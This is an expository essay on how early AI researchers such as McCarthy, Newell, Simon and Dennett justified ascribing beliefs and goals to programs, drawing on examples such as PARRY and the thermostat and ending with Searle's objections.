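# How early AI researchers justified ascribing beliefs and goals to programs

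## Why programs were described in mental terms

Between the mid-1950s and the early 1980s, people who wrote artificial intelligence programs routinely said that the programs knew facts, wanted results and understood sentences. Most did so without comment, but a few argued that such descriptions were correct, or correct under conditions they tried to state. They included John McCarthy of Stanford University, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, Marvin Minsky of MIT, and several builders of programs that conversed in English. To *ascribe* a mental state, such as a belief or a goal, to a system is to say that the system has it. These researchers disagreed about when and why it is justified to ascribe mental states to a machine.

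AI researchers readily described programs in mental terms partly because they thought the old objection that a machine cannot have a purpose had been refuted. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the refutation to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who held that feedback gives a machine purpose. A device with feedback measures how far it is from some set condition and acts to reduce the difference. According to Newell, nobody in AI treated the question as open again, though it remained open outside the field. He also thought that psychology's break with philosophy, complete by about 1910, had left AI with only peripheral contact with the philosophy of mind. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, so his account is better evidence of what AI researchers assumed than of whether they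 were justified. Even if they were, having a purpose in the feedback sense requires much less than having a belief.

### Programs, states and stored facts

A program's *state* at a given moment consists of everything the computer holds in memory for it and the point it has reached in its instructions. The state changes at every step, while the program itself usually stays the same from one run to the next. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), a partial draft of the paper he published in 1979, McCarthy pointed out that someone may have the complete text of a program and still be unable to observe its state. Whatever that person can find out about the state may then be easiest to express as a belief or a want.

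A *data structure* is an arrangement of values in memory that a program's instructions can find, read and change. Suppose an airline's program keeps a table with one row per flight, and the row for the evening flight to Boston ends in a 0. The 0 represents the fact that no seats are left, because some instructions lower the number whenever the airline sells a seat and others read it before offering one. If no instruction ever read the number, it would have no function in the program. The 0 stands for seats rather than suitcases only because of how the program uses it and how the people around the program interpret it.

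### Belief, desire and aboutness

A clerk who says that a program "thinks the flight is full" describes it the way we describe people. Ann may believe, fear or hope that the flight is full. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes* because they are different attitudes to the same proposition, a claim that can be true or false. We explain people's actions mainly by their beliefs and desires. For example, Ann runs because she wants to catch the flight and believes that it leaves in five minutes. One attitude can also be about another. McCarthy wondered when one might rightly say that a machine knows a customer wants a reservation to Boston, could supply it, and won't. Such a machine would have a belief about someone else's desire.

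Programmers could represent nested attitudes as data structures. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes a Stanford program that played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview conducted by teletype. When the interviewer typed "I believe you", the program turned it into the list (I BELIEVE YOU). "I believe you are afraid" became (I BELIEVE (YOU AFRAID)), with the proposition in the inner brackets. These lists represent the interviewer's attitudes, which leaves open whether the program had any of its own.

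Beliefs are also about things. Ann's belief is about a particular aeroplane, which may be delayed or, if the airline invented the flight, may not exist. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, which in this sense has little to do with doing something on purpose. Maps and sentences have it too, but on the usual view they get it from the people who make and read them, whereas Ann's belief is about the aeroplane even if nobody reads it. Much of the dispute over machines is about whether a stored 0 is more like a map or more like Ann's belief.

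Philosophical behaviourism defined mental words by behaviour. To say that a man is afraid is to say that he flees or trembles, or would do so in suitable circumstances. McCarthy objected to this definition, even though it would let a machine qualify if it behaved suitably. He argued in his draft that a mental quality may never show in behaviour because another quality holds it back. For example, he might think someone thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also imagined a behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer by defining its qualities through behaviour, one at a time. McCarthy thought the attempt would fail until the behaviourist postulated a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input-output all at once, and compared the resulting predictions with experiment. Newell and Simon made a related point in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science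 as Empirical Inquiry*, where they said that machines and programs are not black boxes because their designers can open them up and look.

Functionalism reintroduced inner states and defined each mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what other states it produces, and what behaviour it leads to in combination with them. Fear, on this account, is roughly whatever state is caused by threats and leads to suspicion and avoidance. What the system is made of does not matter. Hilary Putnam, who developed the idea in the 1960s, compared mental states with the states of a computing machine, which an engineer can specify completely without mentioning valves or transistors. Functionalism suits anyone who wants to ascribe fear to a program, but it is hard to settle how much of the role the program must fill, because even a simple program can fill a minimal version of almost any role.

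### Mental words in the code

Mental terms entered AI by more than one route. Newell and Simon approached programs as psychologists. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) required such a theory to predict how a person will perform on a given task and to identify the processes the person uses and the mechanisms that carry them out. Their programs expressed the theory, so words such as "goal" were psychological terms from the outset. In their General Problem Solver, "goal" meant a stored description of something to be achieved, and they intended the word to apply to people as well.

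McCarthy came to describe programs in mental terms by way of how people communicate with them. Ordinary programming consists of commands, but the advice taker, a system he proposed in 1958, was meant to accept statements too. McCarthy and Minsky, reporting on the project at MIT, described it as a way of instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A declarative sentence, such as "the car is in the garage", gives the machine a fact without telling it what to do with that fact. Once someone can tell a machine something and see its later behavior change accordingly, it is hard to avoid saying that the machine now knows it.

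The paranoid patient shows most exactly what could stand behind a mental word. Colby and colleagues called it "an actual but non-human case of paranoia", which is a strong claim, and the mechanism they described is small enough to check it against. Three numbers, named Fear, Anger and Mistrust, each run on a scale from 0 to 20. When the program detects a threat or an insult, Fear or Anger rises by the rule

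new value = old value + *r* × (20 − old value)

where *r* is a fraction that depends on the provocation. Take *r* = 0.4 for illustration. An insult lifts Anger from 0 to 8, but from 10 only to 14, since less room remains at the top. After each exchange Anger falls by 1 and Fear by 0.3, so that Anger needs four quiet exchanges to sink from 14 back to 10, and Fear needs fourteen. Any rise in either one pushes Mistrust up as well, and Mistrust falls by only 0.05 an exchange. It also has a floor, which rises with every provocation, so the program ends an interview more mistrustful than it would have been had nobody upset it.

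The program then uses these numbers to choose its replies. When Fear is high, it responds to a question by asking suspiciously why the interviewer wants to know, and in extreme cases it ends the interview. When Anger is high and Fear is lower, it ignores the remark and attacks the interviewer. A compliment calms it unless Mistrust has passed a threshold, in which case the compliment makes it angrier. When an interviewer asked whether it was sure of its story about the Mafia, the program asked whether he didn't believe it, and all three values rose.

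The program's fear had a causal role in the functionalist's sense, though a limited one. It had typical causes, affected another inner state, and changed behaviour in a recognisable direction for some time after the cause had gone. But the program had no parser to work out the grammar of a sentence. It detected threats by looking for key words, and its makers admitted that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

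The term "belief" corresponds to less in the program than "fear" does. Colby and colleagues defined belief as accepting, rejecting or being uncertain about the truth of a representation of some situation, and delusions as false beliefs. The program's delusions, such as that the Mafia spy on it, are prepared statements that it issues when the topic comes up or when it has no better reply. In their description of the program's flow, no step evaluates such a statement and accepts it. The designers built in the difference between the strongly paranoid version, which says that the Mafia know it, and the weak version, which changes the subject to racketeers.

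Researchers nevertheless kept adding mental terms to their descriptions of programs. Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974) summarised a later model of paranoia as a series of processes that attend to the system's "needs, desires, and interests", choose intentions to fulfil those interests, and derive actions from the intentions. By then, researchers were using the everyday way of explaining people's actions as the outline of a program.

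Some AI researchers objected to describing programs in mental terms. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) placed AI on the border of crackpottery, though he was proud of its willingness to explore weird ideas. He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and misleads other people and, above all, himself. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell revived his complaint in a recent essay on fallacies in AI, and the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces it.

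Drew McDermott's suggestion of replacing a program's mental labels with meaningless ones works well as a test of PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient. If its Fear variable is renamed G0001, it is still a number that jumps when certain words come in, falls slowly, and makes the replies more evasive. A reader who knew only this might well guess "fear", or at least "wariness". If the stored sentences about the Mafia lost the label "beliefs", few readers would put it back.

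### Three questions in one

Someone who says a program is frightened may be claiming any of three things, and arguments about machine minds often shift from one to another.

The claim may be that describing the program in mental terms is useful. It is useful because an interviewer who thinks of the program as frightened will expect evasive answers for the next several exchanges, without knowing the value of any variable or the stock of replies. Colby and colleagues proposed to judge their model by whether psychiatrists could tell its interviews from a patient's. Success on such a test would support this claim but would be little evidence for the other two claims.

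The claim may instead be that something inside the machine corresponds to the description. This is true of Fear, where one can point to the corresponding part, but a description can be useful without it. Suppose the airline's program never sells a seat twice, although no data structure states that rule. A clerk may usefully say that the program knows each seat goes to only one passenger, but a search through memory would not find that piece of knowledge. McCarthy's draft allows for such cases, since he chose the sentences in which he stated a machine's beliefs for his own convenience and did not assume that the machine contained them.

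The third claim is that the inner item means something to the machine itself. In the paranoid program, the word "Mafia" is a key linked to other keys, to stored replies and to a rise in Fear. If a meaningless string replaced the word throughout, both in the program and in what the interviewer types, every internal step would be the same. Only the interviewer knows that the Mafia are criminals. One may conclude either that the word never meant anything to the program, or that it would mean something to a system with far more connections, including some to the world outside the teletype. AI researchers mostly took the second view, and in several of their justifications they tried to specify which connections are enough.

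### The justifications in order of date

The main documents fall within about twenty years.

- 1958–59. McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and it appeared in print the next year. The justification that grew out of it is that a program believes what it holds as explicit sentences and reasons from.
- 1969. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence", which brought questions about knowledge and ability into the design of programs.
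- October 1975. Newell and Simon gave their Turing lecture in Minneapolis, and the Association for Computing Machinery printed it in March 1976. They held that a symbol stands for an object when it gives the system access to that object, so that the system can affect it or act in ways that depend on it.
- 1976–79. McCarthy drafted and then published "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines". An ascription is legitimate, he argued, when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view, the intentional stance, on which one predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent.
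- August 1980. Newell gave the address "The Knowledge Level", with a journal version in 1982. He proposed that knowledge belongs to a level of description at which one predicts what an agent will do from what it knows and what its goals are, leaving out how it computes.

The builders of language programs justified speaking of understanding by pointing to performance, such as answering questions correctly or drawing conclusions that a text had left unstated. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by matching key words, and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which answered questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, became the standard examples on opposite sides of the debate. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle denied that any such performance amounted to understanding. The most common reply from AI researchers was that understanding belonged to the whole system, and that Searle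 had looked for it in only one part.

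## McCarthy's test for ascribing beliefs to machines

In the 1979 version of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls a mental description of a machine *legitimate* if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us deal with the machine. A description can be legitimate without being useful.

In McCarthy's example, a machine knows that a customer wants a reservation to Boston. It can make the reservation but won't. If a customer heard this about a human clerk, he would conclude that repeating the request is pointless, that the clerk can make the booking, and that he should find out what is stopping the clerk. Describing the machine this way is legitimate if the description supports the same conclusions about the machine, and useful if those conclusions help the customer get the reservation.

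McCarthy treated information as relative to a space of possibilities. An ascription has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from its state under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. An ascription that held whatever happened would convey no information. "It believes the flight is full" is informative because the same program could have believed there were seats.

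McCarthy conceded that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. But he argued that anyone who wants to state reasonably briefly what is known about a machine's state may have to ascribe mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning qualities with the same structure under other names. So a critic who follows McDermott and replaces "believes" with a meaningless label is still ascribing a quality isomorphic to belief, provided the label keeps the same relations to goals, observations and actions.

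This claim depends on an idea that McCarthy worked out with Hayes in 1969. A way of representing information is *epistemologically adequate* if it can express the information that someone actually has in given circumstances. McCarthy's example is the information we have when we see a partly hidden person. We fill in the rest from earlier looks at him and from what we know about people in general, so our picture of him is partly two-dimensional and partly three-dimensional. A *metaphysically adequate* representation can express the complete facts, whether or not anybody could obtain them. Laplace thought that the positions and velocities of all particles would do this for the universe. But someone who could describe things only in those terms could not record that a man is behind the desk, because they would not know the position of a single particle.

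A machine's memory is hidden in much the same way. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for general readers, McCarthy (1983) imagined a bank customer who says the cash machine thinks he has too little money because it doesn't yet know about that morning's deposit. The customer knows something real about the state of the bank's computer, but he could not restate it in terms of memory cells because he has no idea which cells are involved.

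### Six reasons that survive having the code

A programmer is better placed than the customer, since he can read the listing, the complete text of the program. McCarthy granted that the listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and that one could find this out by simulating the program and the environment together without ever mentioning belief. He still gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs:

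1. The program's present state is usually hidden even from someone who has the listing, so beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to describe it.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may lack the environment's initial conditions and laws in a suitable form. We may still be able to work out the effects of a belief without any computer.
3. Beliefs may allow general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could yield.
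4. The structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
5. That structure is probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A person can often diagnose a false belief by general reasoning, and then read only enough code to find how the program represents the belief and what caused it.
6. A difference in beliefs may be the best way to express how this program differs from another, actual or hypothetical.

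These arguments are not equally strong. The appeal to the designer's intentions covers only machines whose designers thought in terms of beliefs and goals. The appeal to general statements applies more broadly. "The airline program never sells a seat that it believes someone has taken" covers every possible sequence of customers, whereas simulating a thousand days would not establish what happens on the next. Still, a patient programmer might prove the same thing from the program listing without using the word "believes". The example shows that belief is a good unit for generalisations about the program, but not that it is the only one.

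McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological because they concern limits on our ability to acquire knowledge, predict with it and generalise from it. He compared mental descriptions with the other high-level descriptions engineers use for computers. He noted that a programmer can ignore the transistors because the values of the program's variables determine the outcome, whereas beliefs and goals never fully determine it, even when the underlying mechanism is fully determinate. Anyone who predicts from beliefs and goals must therefore expect some failures.

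### A job that will not run

McCarthy's most practical example is the time-sharing system, a large program that lets many people use one computer at once. It divides the machine's time among them so that each can work as though he had his own computer. Such systems often stayed in use for years while people continually made small changes to them, and the people who corrected their errors were often not the people who had written them.

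McCarthy considered a user who complains that the system won't run his program. He listed four things the system might believe: that the user doesn't want to run, that he has just run, that he has used up his quota of computer resources, or that his program needs a resource that is unavailable. McCarthy remarked that testing such hypotheses often takes surprisingly little understanding of the system's internal workings, and he left the tests to the reader.

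The system learns from being told that a user wants to run a job, so the user asks it to list the waiting jobs. If his job is missing, he submits it again. If the job then appears and runs, the system had not known that he wanted to run it.

If the job was in the list all along, the user can try again in the middle of the night, when nobody else is using the machine. A system that wrongly believes he has just had his turn should run his job then, because nobody else is waiting. If the job runs at night but stalls when other people arrive, that suggests the system is wrong about when his job last ran.

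Each user has a separate quota, so a user whose program won't run can ask a colleague with plenty of time left to run it. If it runs for her, but even a one-line program fails for him at any hour, the system's mistake probably concerns his account. If his one-line program runs but the original fails for both of them, the system probably believes that the original needs something unavailable, such as a tape drive that somebody in fact returned an hour ago. He can test this by removing the request for the tape.

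Nobody has opened the listing yet. Whoever does will know what to look for, perhaps a count of minutes used that should have gone back to zero at the start of the month.

The word "believes" is useful in this example because it distinguishes what the system has recorded from what is true. If the user really has exhausted his quota, the system will refuse him in the same way, but nothing needs repair. The ascription also looks legitimate, because a human operator who wrongly thought the quota was gone would turn the user away too, and much the same tests would expose the error. But the method finds only faults that consist of wrong information. If the disk holding the program has failed, the system may have every belief it should have and still not run the job.

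Ordinary users can reason this way too. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagined a home climate controller that knows each family member's preferences and can tell who is in the room. Someone who finds the room too hot may suppose that the controller ranks Grandpa above him and expects Grandpa to come in, that it has confused him with Grandpa, that it has forgotten what he likes, or that it is trying to cool the room but a valve is stuck. A child who can't read the technical manual can still ask a parent to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't here.

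### Robots that know their own physics

These examples might show only that people are slow and program listings are long. McCarthy had a relevant thought experiment about beings who know the laws of their world completely.

McCarthy's example is set in the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game is played on an infinite grid of cells, each in state 0 or state 1. At every step, a cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are in state 1, and a cell in state 1 stays that way if two or three of its neighbours are. Every other cell becomes or remains 0. Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can form self-reproducing universal computers, which can carry out any computation. McCarthy imagined several of these on one grid, programmed to study their world, communicate about it and pursue goals, sometimes cooperating and sometimes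 competing. He called them Life robots.

Each robot can know the grid's rule. If the grid began with finitely many cells in state 1, each robot can also have a record of that starting configuration and so compute the history of its world up to any given step. It can never catch up with the present, because the simulation runs more slowly than the world does.

No method, however clever, can skip ahead for every pattern. A robot with such a method could predict whether it was about to go left or right and then do the opposite, making the prediction false. Turing's proof that no program can decide in general whether other programs will halt has the same structure. Some patterns are still easy to predict far ahead, including static ones and single *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid.

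McCarthy then claimed that to succeed among other robots, a robot will need to ascribe purposes and beliefs to them and predict that they will act in ways they believe will achieve their goals. A designer could build this psychology in, or the robot could learn it from experience. The robot might also derive it from Life's rule and the initial pattern, or find out by experiment how other robots are built. The rule alone would not be enough, because Life allows infinitely many ways to build a robot.

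McCarthy admitted that he had no idea how to prove the claim. His argument about prediction is sound. Even with complete physical knowledge, a reasoner inside such a world would need some shorter description, which answers the suspicion that only slow minds need to ascribe beliefs. His argument that this description would involve beliefs and goals is less secure, because the other robots might have habits regular enough to predict from a table, as people predict tides. But the other robots are solving problems, which favours describing them by their beliefs and goals. A robot blocked on one path to its goal will try another, so its movements may vary a great deal while its goal stays the same.

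McCarthy suggested that any system that solves problems successfully must acquire much of human mental structure, by design or by evolution, and that this structure is not an accident of evolution or physics. He added that we are worse off than the robots, since we know neither the fundamental physics of our world nor its exact initial state.

### One quality at a time

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities separately as far as possible, rather than asking whether robots have minds, because existing machines had "rather varied little minds", with few qualities each and different ones in different machines. Most machines that solve problems seemed to him to have beliefs, but few had beliefs about beliefs, which a program needs to reason about what it doesn't know and where to find out. He thought that love and hate were unnecessary for intelligent behaviour but probably programmable, and that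 humour and the appreciation of beauty were much harder to model.

McCarthy also said he would not try to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". This is a policy, not an argument, and it has limits. What a believer does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, so ascribing to a machine the belief that it is raining, and no goals, predicts nothing about what it will do. McCarthy accepted that beliefs and goals may have to be defined together. The smallest thing one can sensibly ascribe is therefore a cluster of qualities, and a critic who thinks that belief requires language or consciousness can reply that the cluster is much larger than McCarthy supposed. It is fair to ask such a critic what the user could learn from "it believes his quota is exhausted" about a conscious operator that he could not learn from it about the time-sharing system.

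### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) had already defended a similar view. His main example is a person who plays chess against a computer and can predict its next move in three ways.

From the *physical stance* the player would use the laws of nature to trace the electrical events through the machine, which would work in principle but take absurdly long. From the *design stance* he would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part does its job. Dennett thought that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player can instead take the *intentional stance*. He ascribes to the machine goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and some information about the position, then works out the most rational move. The prediction can fail if the machine breaks down or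 is badly designed, if several moves are equally good, or if the player is too weak to find the best move.

Dennett called doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs "misplaced", because his definition of an intentional system requires only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same calculation and reach the same prediction. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and the same person can switch between stances. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for playing against the machine, the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it.

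McCarthy wrote that Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own, but that they differed in emphasis. Dennett had argued that one may ascribe such qualities in general, while McCarthy wanted criteria for ascribing a particular quality to a particular machine. The time-sharing example shows another difference, which McCarthy did not mention. His repairman reasons about beliefs. Dennett was thinking of breakdowns such as flood water in the cabinet, and his predictions do allow for misinformation. But he also held that intentional explanation cannot accommodate poor design, and a quota count that never returns to zero is poor design. McCarthy's example suggests that explanations by design and by belief can be combined, since a design flaw explains how the false belief arose and that belief explains what the system does afterwards.

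McCarthy also thought Dennett had been too generous to chess programs. He argued that their beliefs almost always concern particular positions and include almost no general propositions about chess. No program of the time could represent the claim that Black has a backward pawn (one that has fallen behind its neighbours, so that no other pawn can defend it) and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. A human player who believes this will look first at moves that attack the pawn. McCarthy thought the lack of such beliefs accounted for many of the programs' weaknesses. An opponent who ascribes these beliefs to a program will therefore expect plans that it can't form.

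Dennett and McCarthy disagreed more subtly about logic. Dennett discussed a mouse that sees a cat to its left. We ascribe to it the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. We then expect it to conclude that it had better not go left, by *modus ponens*: from A, and "if A then B", infer B. Dennett thought that, for prediction, we are largely free to ascribe to the mouse either a rule of inference or a belief in the corresponding logical truth. McCarthy insisted on distinguishing the two. Many programs used modus ponens, but to believe it a program would need a language for making statements about sentences, and would have to be able to reason about its own ability to use new facts. The two descriptions may predict the same behaviour in the mouse, but they describe different machines to someone building a program that must work out whether a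 new fact would help it.

McCarthy disagreed more sharply after Dennett wrote in *The Intentional Stance* that being a true believer consists entirely in being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy. In his notes on the book (1990), McCarthy replied that we usually want more than prediction. For example, we want to be able to state that nothing I say will convince someone that 2 + 2 = 5, which covers every possible conversation. He added that one could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still not know that energy is conserved. In the draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), he ranked Dennett among the contemporary philosophers closest to AI in attitude, but complained that Dennett's work never became concrete enough.

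### The light switch

If a machine has beliefs whenever some observer finds it useful to say so, it is hard to see what could fail to have them. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993), which proposed programming computers directly in terms of beliefs and commitments, accepted that anything can be described in mental terms. Shoham's example was a light switch, described as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will. It does so whenever it believes that we want current, and we communicate our wishes by flicking it. Shoham found this description coherent but pointless, because we understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply.

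The example shows that an ascription can be legitimate by McCarthy's test without being useful. The story about the switch is at least arguably legitimate, because it distinguishes one state from another and expresses something like what we would mean about an obliging servant. But whether it is useful depends on who is describing the switch. Shoham noted that young children explain the movement of clouds by saying that they follow us around, and that such explanations give way as knowledge grows. If the switch's beliefs depend on an observer's ignorance, explaining the wiring to that observer could remove them.

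Shoham required more than coherence to justify ascribing belief to a component of a machine. He asked for a precise theory of belief that corresponds to the ordinary use of the word, and for demonstrations that the component obeys the theory and that the theory plays a nontrivial part in analysing or designing the machine. He modelled these requirements on research into networks of processors that exchange messages. In that research, a processor *knows* a fact in a given state of the network if the fact is true in every possible state of the network in which the processor's internal state is the same.

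Suppose processor A sends processor B a message over a line that sometimes loses messages. Until a reply comes, A's internal state is the same whether or not the message arrived, so A does not know that B has received it. When B's acknowledgement arrives, A enters a state that can occur only if B has the message, so A now knows that B has it. B can't tell whether its acknowledgement got through, so B does not yet know that A knows. Using this definition of knowledge, researchers could prove that certain message protocols work. Shoham admitted that one could in principle replace every use of "knows" with a statement about the states of processors, but those statements would become complicated and lose the intuition.

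Under this definition, a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows, which departs from common sense. This did no harm for such simple messages, but Shoham observed that it would make the theory useless for reasoning about codes that depend on consequences being hard to compute.

Shoham's requirements protect well against arbitrary labelling, but they still allow a light switch to have knowledge. If only a person can move a switch to "on", a switch in that position satisfies the definition and knows that someone moved it. The requirement that the theory be useful rules this out. McCarthy's best reply was therefore to accept that a switch can have knowledge and deny that this matters. He held that merely saying a machine has beliefs conveys little, and that the interesting questions are which beliefs it has and what they explain. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs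 as are needed to explain the behaviour, so a stone gets none. In *Ascriptionism* (1983), an unpublished draft, he dismissed the philosophical search for the limits of belief as "useless pedantry" and recommended studying the central cases, on which almost everyone agrees.

### Convenience and truth

Ascribing a mental state to a machine can be convenient even when it is false, as when a bored driver says that his car is sulking. Dennett's 1971 paper does little to answer this objection, since he claimed only that we find it necessary for prediction to treat the chess computer *as if* it had beliefs.

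In *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy took the bolder view that entities have mental properties only in the sense that people can usefully ascribe such properties to them. On this view, a child says that the dog Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand for the same reason that a physicist ascribes momentum or entropy. No one observes these properties directly, but ascribing them helps make sense of what we do observe. McCarthy had argued in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that the statement "the dog wants to go out" is useful because it is connected with what the dog did, a prediction of its next movement, and facts about its nerves, though it is not an abbreviation for any of these.

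The comparison with physics is imperfect, as McCarthy's own draft shows. Two physicists who measure properly will agree about a body's momentum, but McCarthy admitted that different people ascribe beliefs by somewhat different rules, and that whether a child ascribes a belief can depend on events she would later call irrelevant. His notes on Dennett describe a case with no single right answer, in which a frog snaps at a lead pellet. We may say that the frog's eye mistook the pellet for a fly, that the eye correctly reported a dark object and the brain made the mistake, or that the frog simply eats dark objects. McCarthy thought we could choose any of these descriptions, though the last explains less than one that gives the frog a desire to satisfy its hunger.

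So one ascription can be worse than another even where none is uniquely correct, and this is the best reply to the objection. Usefulness in McCarthy's test depends on evidence, not on comfort. In McCarthy's view, someone who says "this terminal hates me" and hits it is being silly, even if it relieves his feelings. A user who thinks the system believes his quota is gone may be just as annoyed, but his colleague's run can prove him wrong.

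The objector may still want a fact about belief that holds whether or not it is useful to ascribe the belief. McCarthy denied that there is such a fact, for people as well as machines. This is the hardest part of his position to accept, because our own beliefs don't seem to depend on an observer. When Ann runs for her flight because she believes it leaves in five minutes, she didn't form that belief by finding it useful to ascribe it to herself.

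## The thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy's best-known example of a machine with beliefs is a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He did so anyway, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who regarded such talk as intellectually sloppy, and partly because the device is simple enough to show everything that the ascription involves.

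Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. It turns the heat on when the temperature falls to 19 and off when it rises to 21. Between those temperatures it changes nothing. In his simplest ascription, McCarthy gives the thermostat three possible beliefs and one goal, that the room should be OK.

| State of the thermostat | Ascribed belief | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Registers 19 degrees or less | The room is too cold | Too cold (heat goes on) |
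| Registers between 19 and 21 | The room is OK | None (heat stays as it was) |
| Registers 21 degrees or more | The room is too hot | Too hot (heat goes off) |

As a room cools through 20 degrees with the furnace off, the thermostat believes that the room is OK. At 19 it believes the room is too cold, and the furnace starts. When the room warms back through 20 with the furnace running, the thermostat again believes that the room is OK. Its state is the same both times, so it has no belief about whether the heat is on. In many real thermostats a switch stays closed until the room reaches 21, but its position shows only the last signal sent to the furnace, and the switch would stay closed even if the furnace had run out of oil.

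McCarthy also said the thermostat has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs, so it can believe the room is too hot without believing that it believes this. Nor does it need the concept "too cold". A person who has that concept can apply it to soup or bathwater, but the thermostat has a single state that we describe with a sentence of several words. McCarthy wrote that the internal structure of the sentence belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

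These three beliefs meet McCarthy's general conditions for a good ascription because they don't conflict, they come from observation, and they lead to actions that serve the goal. McCarthy claimed a modest intellectual benefit from ascribing them, since thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms and the same three beliefs fit all of them. But the description "turns the heat on at 19 and off at 21" also fits all of them. The variety of mechanisms is a reason to describe thermostats at a higher level than their parts, but it does not settle whether that description should mention belief.

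McCarthy also considered a slightly richer ascription, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which version was better in general, but he preferred the richer one if the thermometer might be wrong. Suppose a room that should be at 20 degrees is at 18 and the furnace stays off. With three beliefs, we can only say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is OK. With the richer set, it may believe that the room is at 20, because its thermometer reads two degrees high, or that the room should be at 18, because somebody knocked the dial. Which belief is wrong determines whether to replace the thermometer or turn the dial back.

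### Stuck valves, cut wires and cars

McCarthy applied this vocabulary to a fault in his own heating system. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to their areas, and another told the furnace when to heat the central reservoir. When it became too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

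Both hypotheses about belief were false, but the mental description still helped to locate the fault. If the system "tried but couldn't", the fault lay somewhere after the decision. McCarthy saw no reason to add that the system *knew* it couldn't, since it had no way to detect the failure, report it or allow for it. The household coped by shutting everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both parts warm up together. McCarthy remarked that the system was physically capable of doing this itself but had neither the knowledge nor the will. With plumbers becoming more expensive and microcomputers cheaper, he thought someone should design a system that knew whether its actions had succeeded. Listing the beliefs a machine lacks can thus show what to build into the next one.

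It is harder to justify ascribing beliefs to a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, because those beliefs no longer have any effect. McCarthy still wanted to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since this might help someone repair the system. If the thermostat knows the room is too cold and the furnace does nothing, the repairman should check what lies between them. McCarthy's "excuse", as he called it, was that our language lets us distinguish a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. We would have no reason to ascribe a belief about any room to the same parts in a box of spares. So whether the thermostat has a belief depends partly on what system we consider it part of.

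McCarthy did not think that belief was mainly a matter of complexity. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, and perhaps also to computer hardware considered without its program. His criteria suggest that this is because a car goes where the driver steers it, and supposing that it wants to get somewhere explains nothing further. However, the engine's cooling system usually contains a thermostat, which by his reasoning would have beliefs about the coolant even though the car as a whole has none.

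### Searle's two arguments

Searle thought that the thermostat discredited the theory. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His first argument against McCarthy is short:

1. The study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't.
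2. A theory that denies such a fact is false.
3. McCarthy's theory denies this one.

Searle said he was asserting this without argument, so his argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. Scientists sometimes give up the facts they started from. Astronomers once took it as given that the earth stands still, but they gave that up for a theory that explained much more. McCarthy himself described the benefit of ascribing beliefs to thermostats as modest, so to overturn the first premise he would have to show a larger gain in the theory of belief as a whole.

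Searle's other argument is that the theory loses its subject:

1. A science of the mind must be able to tell mental systems from others.
2. The difference must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
3. If a thermostat literally has beliefs, so do most of the other machines in the room.
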